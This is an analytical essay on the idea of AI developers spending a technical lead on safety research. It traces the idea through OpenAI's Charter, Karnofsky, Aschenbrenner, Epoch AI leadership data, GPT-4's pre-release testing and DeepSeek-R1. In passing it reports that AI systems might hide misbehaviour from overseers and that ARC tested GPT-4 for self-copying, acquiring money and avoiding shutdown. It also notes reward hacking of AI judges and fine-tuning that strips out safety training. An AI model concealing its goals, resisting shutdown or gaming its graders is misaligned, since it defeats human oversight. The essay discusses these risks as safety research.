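# Spending a technical lead on AI safety: the plan and why shrinking leads weakened it

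## The plan to spend a lead on safety

An AI developer has a lead when its nearest rival would need some months to match what it can do now. For years, many people who worried about advanced AI hoped that a careful developer would build up such a lead and then use it for safety. As its systems came near the point where they could do catastrophic damage, the developer would slow or stop the work that makes them more capable and use the time for research on making them safe. Once it had good enough answers, it would go on, ideally still in front. People in the field call this spending the lead, or burning it, because rivals keep advancing and each month of caution brings them about a month closer.

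Most of the research done during the pause would be alignment research, which aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Training a system to stop misbehaving may also teach it to hide what it would do until people can no longer stop it, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). Checking for this is slow, and nobody yet knows how long it would take.

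The pause comes late in the plan because some safety work, such as testing control mechanisms, requires the dangerous system or something close to it. Methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. If this work takes six months, the company with the most powerful system in the world has to pause development for six months, and a company level with a less scrupulous competitor would lose first place by doing so. A lead also lets a company accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker for a while, which a company in a tight race couldn't do without falling behind.

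The plan is attractive because one company can carry it out without a treaty, a law or its competitors' consent. Its advocates have disagreed about who should hold the lead and how to use it.

### From OpenAI's Charter to Aschenbrenner

OpenAI committed itself to a version of the idea in its Charter, which first appeared in April 2018 according to Willison (2026). The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years"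 as a typical trigger.

This promise depends on the runner-up, while most versions of the plan depend on the leader. OpenAI would stop competing and help the project in front, which would then have a longer lead to spend on safety. How much longer depends on the company in third place. If that company is a month behind OpenAI and has made no such promise, the leader gains a month. OpenAI also named no outside judge of whether a competitor was careful or how close it was to AGI, so the decision would fall largely to the people with the most to lose from it. Elsewhere in the Charter, the company said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gives it a continuing reason not to decide that it is time to step aside.

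On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that left out the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he doesn't commit anyone to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI is probably moving in that direction, but the evidence doesn't quite show that it has abandoned the promise, because it announced no such change and the 2018 Charter was still on its website in August 2026.

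Karnofsky made the fullest case for having a careful company in the lead. In 2022 he compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which moving too fast sets off a mine and moving too slowly lets someone reckless go first. In 2023 he proposed four measures: alignment research, standards backed by monitoring, better information security at AI companies, and "successful, careful" AI projects. He called them a playbook rather than a plan because each helps somewhat even if the others fail.

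The modest form of Karnofsky's argument for careful projects doesn't require a lead. A competitive company that is more worried about alignment than its peers can spend its earnings on safety research. It can develop governance and security practices for other companies to copy, which is much easier than inventing them. It can employ safety-minded people who later take their experience and credibility to other companies or into government. Karnofsky thought such a company need not speed up the field much, as long as it never released anything more advanced than what others had already released.

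The ambitious version of the plan needs a lead of several months. By then, he supposed, the company would have AI systems at roughly human level and could set huge numbers of them to work on alignment and on assessing the danger. If alignment could not be solved in time, the company might at least produce demonstrations of the risk strong enough to change other people's minds. Elsewhere he described a company months ahead of its competition that puts its money, its best people and its AI systems into safety research and publishes the results for everyone. In that version, rivals who catch up also get the safety measures, so some of the benefit remains after the lead is gone.

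Karnofsky called careful projects the trickiest item on his list, with the highest downside. His own objections were serious ones:

- An AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell that its leaders won't.
- Until AI systems become dangerous on a global scale, there is nearly always an argument for moving as fast as possible and raising money now, so as to stay relevant and do good later.
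- Many people in his audience believed that working at any AI company speeds up a dangerous technology and is therefore wrong.

He answered the last of these by arguing that one company's effect on the overall pace can be small, and that abstaining would not lead others to abstain, since most people building AI don't share the worry. He had much less of an answer on trust. He thought the common view of which companies were relatively responsible had some value and was not wildly wrong, but he knew of no failsafe way to check it. He also disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

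A reader also pointed out to Karnofsky at the time that every company can believe it is the careful one, and that no company can be sure when the moment to pause has arrived. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who think constantly about the risks should be able to judge the moment, but that in practice a pause would become likely only through work done beforehand, for instance on safety standards. His own list of objections weakens this reply. If there is nearly always a good argument for moving fast today, a company without a fixed threshold can put off the pause indefinitely, even if its leaders act in good faith at every step.

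Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries instead of companies in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", he wrote, referring to the lead of the United States and its allies over China. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would take over AI research and drive progress from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps within months. Keeping that period safe might require delaying for six months partway through, or using a large share of computing power for alignment instead of for increasing capability. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it for this purpose, but he thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

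By his figures, a developer with a two-year lead could delay six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind after the same delay.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty could serve the same purpose. In a close race, he argued, either side would be too tempted to break the agreement and start a crash programme, because doing so could give it a lead the other might never close. He proposed to offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. But spending the lead on safety conflicts with his other reason for valuing it, which was that a few months of lead on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might decide the military balance. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to keep every month of its lead, and a rival that believed it would have a strong reason to hurry.

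### Whose lead, and over whom

Karnofsky meant one company's lead over all the others. For a company in San Francisco, the closest competitors are mostly other American companies. Aschenbrenner meant the American lead over Chinese developers. A third kind of lead is that of closed models over open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can only send it requests.

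The remedy depends on which of these leads is short. American companies answer to the same courts and legislature, and two that both wanted to slow down could in principle strike a deal, though Karnofsky noted that they would have to design it with antitrust law in mind. A pause that includes Chinese developers needs either some understanding between governments or controls on what reaches China. With open weights, there may be nobody to negotiate with. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, and any of them can try to remove its safety training. A Chinese company that publishes its weights narrows two of these leads at once.

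A developer can safely pause only until the nearest rival that would build the dangerous system without adequate precautions catches up. For example, a company might be three months ahead of an American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. It would have about nine months if the American competitor would stop at the same point and do the same safety work, but only three if that competitor would press on. Similarly, a government may be two years ahead of its adversary but have little time for a pause because two domestic companies are racing each other week by week.

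More developers near the front make this worse, because only one has to be willing to go ahead. Having more resources doesn't protect a leader for long either. In a comment Karnofsky published with his playbook, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that effective computing power (the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms) was growing at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can create the same danger within one to two years. Shulman concluded that holding others back gains only limited time, but he still thought an extra three, six or twelve months could be enough to get alignment to work.

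The careless rival is also likely to be a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after someone else has shown it to be possible. Following is easier than leading because the follower knows the goal can be reached, often knows roughly which approach succeeded, and can skip the experiments that failed.

### A budget in months

All of this fits into a simple budget:

*usable lead = lead − reserve − time lost to copying*

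The lead is measured against the nearest careless rival. The reserve is how many months ahead the company still wants to be when the pause ends. The company needs a reserve because its estimate of the rival may be wrong, and because a company that ends the pause level with a careless competitor has lost most of its influence over what happens next. The time lost to copying is the time the rival gains from the leader's own work, through stolen files, departing staff, published details, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The usable lead is what remains after subtracting the reserve and the time lost to copying, and a pause works only if the necessary safety work fits inside it.

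The figures below are invented for illustration. Both companies need six months of safety work and make the same deductions.

| Invented figures, in months | Company with a long lead | Company with a short lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over nearest careless rival | 12 | 4 |
| Reserve | 3 | 3 |
| Time lost to copying | 2 | 2 |
| Usable lead | 7 | −1 |
| Safety work needed | 6 | 6 |
| Does the pause work? | Yes, with a month to spare | No |

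The second company's lead is a third of the first company's, but none of it is usable because the deductions don't shrink along with the lead. Cutting its reserve to one month would leave it one usable month for six months of work. With these deductions, any company that needs six months of safety work must start with a lead of at least eleven months. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) derived a similar dependence in a formal model of a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, if all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a ceiling of complete safety.

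Anyone who estimates a lead by counting the months between one company's past models and a rival's equivalents has already accounted for the usual amount of copying, so they should subtract only the extra copying that would result from the pause. A company also doesn't have to stop capability research outright. If it moves half of its research effort from capability to safety, it might lose its lead at about half the speed, but it would also do safety work at about half the speed, so the total safety work it can do before losing the lead stays roughly the same.

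The most important caution is that AI systems could change how much work gets done in a month. Karnofsky hoped a lead of only several months could be enough because AI systems would do the alignment research, in such numbers that they would finish years of work in a few months. If he was right, the figure in the "safety work needed" row falls, and a short lead may suffice. But the same systems can do capability research. A rival that has its own version, or has stolen the leader's, would also get much more done in a month, so a reserve that looked safe at the old pace may no longer be, and mistakes in the rest of the budget would do more harm.

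### What has to be true

The plan works only if a developer has a lead, knows it has one, keeps it after releasing the model, and is willing to spend it.

A company can work to get a lead, but the length of that lead also depends on its rivals. Even Aschenbrenner, whose argument required a long American lead, treated it as fragile. He expected Western companies to stay well ahead by default because they had made the key algorithmic discoveries, but he thought lax security would give China the advantage.

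A company can't easily tell how long its lead is, because it sees its own unreleased models but mostly sees only the products its rivals have put on sale. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an actor that overestimates a rival's capability may invest too much in its own capability, and so create more risk than it would have with accurate information. Such a company has months it could spend on safety but doesn't believe it does. A company that underestimates its rival may start a six-month pause and lose its lead before the pause ends.

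The careful company in Karnofsky's plan has to sell something to succeed, but a product shows every competitor what is possible. Karnofsky warned that news of what the most advanced systems can do may spur incautious developers to race harder and give them an idea of what to aim for. He proposed that the company release nothing more advanced than what others have released, keeping its more advanced models to itself. That preserves its lead as long as nobody steals them. Aschenbrenner thought the essential recipe for a leading model could be explained in a one-hour call, and that a rival who stole the weights could skip the training altogether. Keeping the lead hidden also costs money, because the company pays to build models that it doesn't sell while it competes for investors and staff with companies that sell everything they have.

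A company with a lead must also be willing to spend it on safety. Much of the early discussion treated the race as a trap, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do it first. On that view, a company with a lead could slow down because it would no longer have to fear the others. By July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and he firmly rejected this description of the race. In his view, too many of the participants actually want to race. If he is right, some companies would not spend even a long lead on safety, so it matters a great deal which company is ahead. The leader may also be reluctant to slow down, because a company usually gets to the front by moving fast, and by then it has investors, customers and employees who expect it to continue.

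## GPT-4 and the narrowing gap between American developers, 2022–2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, when it was well ahead of any other language model on the market. OpenAI spent about six months of the time in between on safety work. At first sight, this fits the plan of using a technical lead to delay a release for the sake of safety. GPT-4 then led a broad index of AI capability for almost a year. None of the 17 models that have led the index since has stayed at the top for 100 days.

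### What OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4

Most of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 aimed to make the model fit to sell to the public. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the model's risks, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to attack the model and look for harmful behaviour. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it built classifiers to spot customers who were misusing it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and scored 40% higher on an internal test of factual accuracy. OpenAI made these measurements itself and conceded that users could still get round the safeguards.

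One test, by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), came closer to the dangers that the plan is meant to address. It checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 did badly, but ARC couldn't train the model further for the task and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant respects. OpenAI itself called for more experiments to reach a reliable judgement. Even with seven months between the end of training and the release, the most important outside test was only preliminary. That did little harm in 2023 because GPT-4 was probably too weak to be dangerous in this way.

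OpenAI delayed a release but never claimed to have stopped work on more capable systems during testing. A company that only delays a release loses sales and publicity but keeps most of its lead, because its research can continue and its rivals can't study the unreleased model.

During those months OpenAI also released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a GPT-3.5 model. It launched on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI used lessons from its users to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT also showed competitors that the market for such systems was enormous. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, the chatbot reached a million users in five days, Google declared a "code red", and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT had probably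 pushed others to release their models.

OpenAI had worried that a race would lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and it gave this as one of its reasons for the six months of safety work. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI added that a quiet launch has limited effect when the public can easily use the new capability. It didn't say whether the forecast had changed its launch date.

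In hindsight, OpenAI could have kept its lead despite the extra delay. No competitor released a better model until 29 February 2024, so a launch in September 2023 would still have put OpenAI more than five months ahead, unless the delay had sped up its rivals. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in March 2023. It knew Google was hurrying, but it didn't know what Google or Anthropic had in development.

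Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared six days before GPT-4, disclosed that the company had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022, some months before GPT-4 was ready. Anthropic decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between the model and "the public state of the art" was smaller.

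Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back was close to Karnofsky's rule against releasing anything ahead of the market. Anthropic kept to it for most of a year, while OpenAI won the users and the publicity. The rule's weakness is that it lets competitors decide when the waiting ends. Anthropic could do safety research on an unreleased Claude for as long as public models lagged behind it, and ChatGPT shortened that time. Anthropic also measured its position against the models on sale, but OpenAI had GPT-4 internally from August 2022, and Anthropic released nothing that scored higher until 2024. Anthropic was probably behind OpenAI for part of the time it was holding Claude back as too advanced for the market.

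### How long models stay on top

In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's scores on more than 50 tests into one number. Lee counted how many days each leading model stayed on top before a newly released one beat it. GPT-4 lasted 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's o1 came second with 98 days. The median for the 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks.

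An average of test scores wouldn't work for this purpose, because developers stop reporting results on easy tests and move on to harder ones. Instead, Epoch AI fits a curve to each test, and estimates every model's capability at the same time:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − d)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch infers the difficulty from scores instead of setting it by hand. A test counts as difficult if models that do well on other tests do badly on it. This lets Epoch compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Each model needs at least four test results.

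The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later pace, one point equals about 24 days of progress.

Developers supply some of the results behind the scores and may pick flattering ones, though Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds data, so past rankings can shift a little. It also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5's estimated score is 150, but the confidence interval runs from about 147 to 156, which is wider than the gaps between most successive leaders.

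The biggest omission from Epoch's figures is models that developers haven't released. Epoch counts a model's lead from its release, so GPT-4's 352 days exclude the seven months in which OpenAI already had it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 had taken first place, but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Epoch later scored o3 at 147.1 and o1 at 142.7. So for nearly all of o1's 98 days at the top, OpenAI had a model that may have been about three and a half months of progress ahead, although OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it. By 2026 companies were holding back whole models on safety grounds. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appears in Epoch's table without a score.

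### Does a short stay at the top mean a short lead?

Epoch's seven-week figure measures how long a model stays in first place, which can differ from the size of its developer's lead. If two exactly level companies each released a new model every four months, two months apart, each model would hold first place for two months even though neither company had a lead. Conversely, a company that is far ahead may beat its own model every few weeks, so each of its models would hold first place only briefly.

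OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it led for 61 days. It was then passed by OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version that scored only 0.48 points higher, or about twelve days of progress. No other company passed GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. Since only a rival can end a company's lead, 103 days is the better estimate of OpenAI's lead.

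The same calculation for six successive leaders, from Epoch's scores and release dates, gives these results:

| Model | Released | Score | Days until any model beat it | Days until another company beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | 103 (Google) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 | 42 (Google) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 | 23 (OpenAI) |
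| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 | 56 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 | 70 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 | 84 (Anthropic) |

It took a median of about six and a half weeks for any model to beat these six, and nine weeks for another company's model to do so. The nine-week lead is longer than Epoch's figure suggests but far shorter than GPT-4's 352 days. The next leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, was still ahead when Epoch's data ended in June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had come within 0.3 points of it 47 days after its release.

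*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on Epoch's findings, described the lead as having changed hands 17 times. Those changes were between models, and the lead passed between companies less often. On Epoch's scores, an OpenAI model held first place from 10 June 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for the 23 days when Gemini 3 Pro led. Some of the margins were tiny. When OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026, OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher. But staggered release dates can't explain the whole pattern, because the newest model would usually have been the best if the companies had been level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored three points lower than GPT-5, even though Anthropic released it almost eight weeks later. OpenAI seems to have had a small, real lead for much of that year.

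The 103-day estimate of GPT-5's lead could still be too high or too low. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 3.4 points, about 83 days of progress at the usual pace. If Google's best system had improved smoothly, it would have matched GPT-5 in late August 2025, only three weeks after GPT-5's release. Progress inside a company isn't that smooth, so three weeks is a rough lower estimate of the lead. OpenAI's real lead was more than 103 days if it waited longer between finishing GPT-5 and releasing it than Google did with Gemini 3 Pro.

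Google's lead with Gemini 3 Pro was probably shorter than the 23 days that passed before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. That is too little time to develop and test a new model from the start, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.2 close to ready when Google's model came out. Google may have led by a few days, or not at all.

The uncertainty is large, but the conclusion for the plan doesn't depend on the exact number. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5 for six months, about as long as it worked on GPT-4's safety, Google and Anthropic would both have had better models on sale by the time it was released in February 2026, and Anthropic's would have been more than five points ahead. OpenAI's research would have continued during the delay, so the company might not have fallen behind. But if it had stopped the research as well, as the plan requires, it would have lost its lead after about three months and been behind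 for the rest of the pause.

The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch's chart also partly reflects how unusual the model was at launch. That is a fair reason not to treat 352 days as the norm before competition shortened leads. The data include only one lead of that length, and Epoch has no reliable scores for models from before 2023.

### Why American companies catch up

The spread of knowledge between developers is easiest to trace through staff moves. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and training data. They then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They took that experience to Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024. Classifying documents does not prevent this kind of transfer, because former employees remember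 what they learned. OpenAI recognized the general problem, listing "tacit knowledge transfer between scientists" among the things that might speed up the international race.

Published methods mattered a great deal at the start and probably matter less now. The basic ingredients of GPT-4 were all public: a neural network called a transformer, training to predict the next word, and fine-tuning on human ratings of the model's answers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) named these ingredients but withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research either. This secrecy may have helped GPT-4 stay ahead for so long. The gaps still shrank afterwards, so something other than open publication must have caused much of the narrowing.

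One possible explanation for the narrowing gap is that developers learned from their rivals what was possible. Google, for example, already had language models when ChatGPT came out, and it rushed out a chatbot after seeing the demand. The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a better test because it involved a new technique. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Anthropic released its own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, and it scored within a point of OpenAI's o1. This fits the idea that rivals learn from a demonstration where to put their effort, but Anthropic may already have been working on the same technique.

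It is harder to show that the developers had similar budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and were using some of the same banks, according to Inside Retail, so they were at least drawing on the same pool of investors. But estimates of the computing power used to train individual models vary widely. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used more than seven times as much training computation as GPT-5, though it marks both figures as speculative. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored three points lower. If the estimates are even roughly right, American companies have ended up close together despite spending quite different amounts on training.

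Shared hardware suppliers should also narrow the gap between AI developers, because no developer can keep better hardware to itself for long if chipmakers and cloud companies will sell to anyone who can pay. It is hard to tell how much this contributed, because developers disclose so little. OpenAI said that it had designed a supercomputer for its models with Microsoft's cloud business, but it kept the details of GPT-4's hardware secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4's long lead came from better machines rather than better methods.

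## DeepSeek-R1 and the gap with Chinese and open-weight models

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics problems and programming contests. DeepSeek published R1's weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Any laboratory that could afford the computing could now use a technique that only OpenAI had demonstrated four months earlier.

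Open-weight models had taken much longer to match GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the WeirdML benchmark, Meta's Llama-3-405B matched it more than a year after its release. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on the same benchmark, but it still trailed the closed ones.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3, a general-purpose language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. They wanted V3 to work through problems at length and check its work as it went. They also wanted to avoid paying people to write solutions for it to imitate, partly because they suspected that human examples would limit what it could find on its own.

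The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards were based on simple rules. For a maths problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The team did not use another AI model to judge reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses and raise its score without giving better answers.

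Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The algorithm compared every attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

*advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the four correct ones more likely and answers like the other twelve less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that can already get hard questions right some of the time.

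DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and called the result R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, and by the end it used words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make a usable product, the team went back to V3 and trained it in four stages:

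1. They fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which they had made by rewriting R1-Zero's correct solutions.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3 on the mixture.
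4. They ran a shorter round of reinforcement learning, in which other models also scored the answers to general requests for helpfulness and safety.

The later stages improved the model's mathematics only slightly, to 79.8% on the AIME, and R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science. They helped much more with programming, where the model's rating on contest problems rose from 1444 to 2029, and with general user requests, where its score on one benchmark rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The first stage, which was the simplest and is the easiest for others to repeat, was therefore enough for mathematics and science but not for programming.

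DeepSeek then made six smaller models by distillation, fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. When it instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. For a developer with a small model, training on a strong model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning and needed far less computing.

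DeepSeek may have had some help of this kind itself. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny including them on purpose. They also tested their method on a small Alibaba maths model from August 2024, before there were any reasoning models to copy, and its AIME score rose from 7.9% to 22.3%. This is good evidence that the method works without a reasoning model to imitate, but it doesn't rule out that R1 gained something from American models.

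### How good R1 was, and what it cost

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the full version of o1, dated 17 December 2024, which was stronger than the September preview. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
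| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on contest problems, which DeepSeek could train it on directly because a program can check the answers. It was weaker than o1 on scientific knowledge, factual recall and one of the two practical coding tests. In blind votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, after the site adjusted for writing style.

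R1 was released four months after OpenAI had shown that the technique worked, and little more than a month after the model it roughly equalled. Neither gap measures OpenAI's real lead, because OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December.

DeepSeek's published costs caused much of the excitement. Guo and colleagues estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 ran on 512 chips and took less than twelve days in total.

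The R1 figure leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Willison reported that DeepSeek put V3's training at 2,788,000 chip-hours and $5,576,000, about 19 times the cost of the R1 stages. Together they cost about $5.9 million, which is still cheap given that Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 on a comparable model.

But $5.9 million is only the price of the successful runs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* made this objection to the V3 figure when it was new, and analysts at Bank of America called the figure misleading because it excluded research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The R1 figure also leaves out costs. Guo and colleagues describe trials on smaller models and two other training methods that they tried and gave up, but their cost table excludes these,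 along with salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek had reportedly bought about 50,000 chips of the same generation for about $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If so, R1's final training used about 1% of them.

Publishing the weights also released R1 without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, which checks suspicious conversations and can retract an answer. In a test of 1,120 questions that DeepSeek designed, 8.5% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter and 25.2% without it, against 9.0% for o1. Anyone who downloads R1 has to build their own filter. Guo and colleagues also warn that further training by users could undo the safety training inside the model. This matters for a plan that depends on the lead over the nearest careless developer, because after an open release that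 developer can be anyone with enough hardware to run the model.

### The reaction at OpenAI

On 27 January 2025, as R1 was alarming American investors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "impressive model" and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". He also said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Four days later, when a Reddit user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, he replied that OpenAI's models would still be better, but that the company would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*).

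The head of the company that had led the field since GPT-4 was conceding that its lead would be shorter, and he responded by releasing models sooner. Under the plan to spend a lead on safety, the leader uses its spare months to slow down, but this one sped up when it had fewer of them. Critics of the plan would have predicted this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because moving a release date doesn't necessarily speed up research, and few people thought the models of early 2025 were dangerous enough to justify a pause.

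One of those critics, Steven Adler, had led safety work at OpenAI. On the same day as Altman's first comments, he announced that he had quit late in 2024, after four years there. He left before DeepSeek released R1, but his argument described the weakness that R1 exposed. He wrote that even if one laboratory wanted to develop AGI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up. He called this "a really bad equilibrium" and asked laboratories to be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop it.

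If Adler was right, a careful company can't escape the trap by being ahead, because followers who skip the safety work will always gain on it. Karnofsky would answer that a long enough lead still gives the company time, but R1 made such a lead look less likely.

### Amodei's case that little had changed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 29 January that people had greatly overstated the threat DeepSeek posed to American leadership in AI. He argued that its releases made American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China more important. He focused mostly on V3, which he considered the real technical advance. The Decoder reported that he thought R1 built largely on existing approaches.

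Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. Sonnet, he said, was still notably better on many tests. He thought it fair to say that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money, but "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested". He disclosed that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, whereas some commentators were comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with billions spent by American companies.

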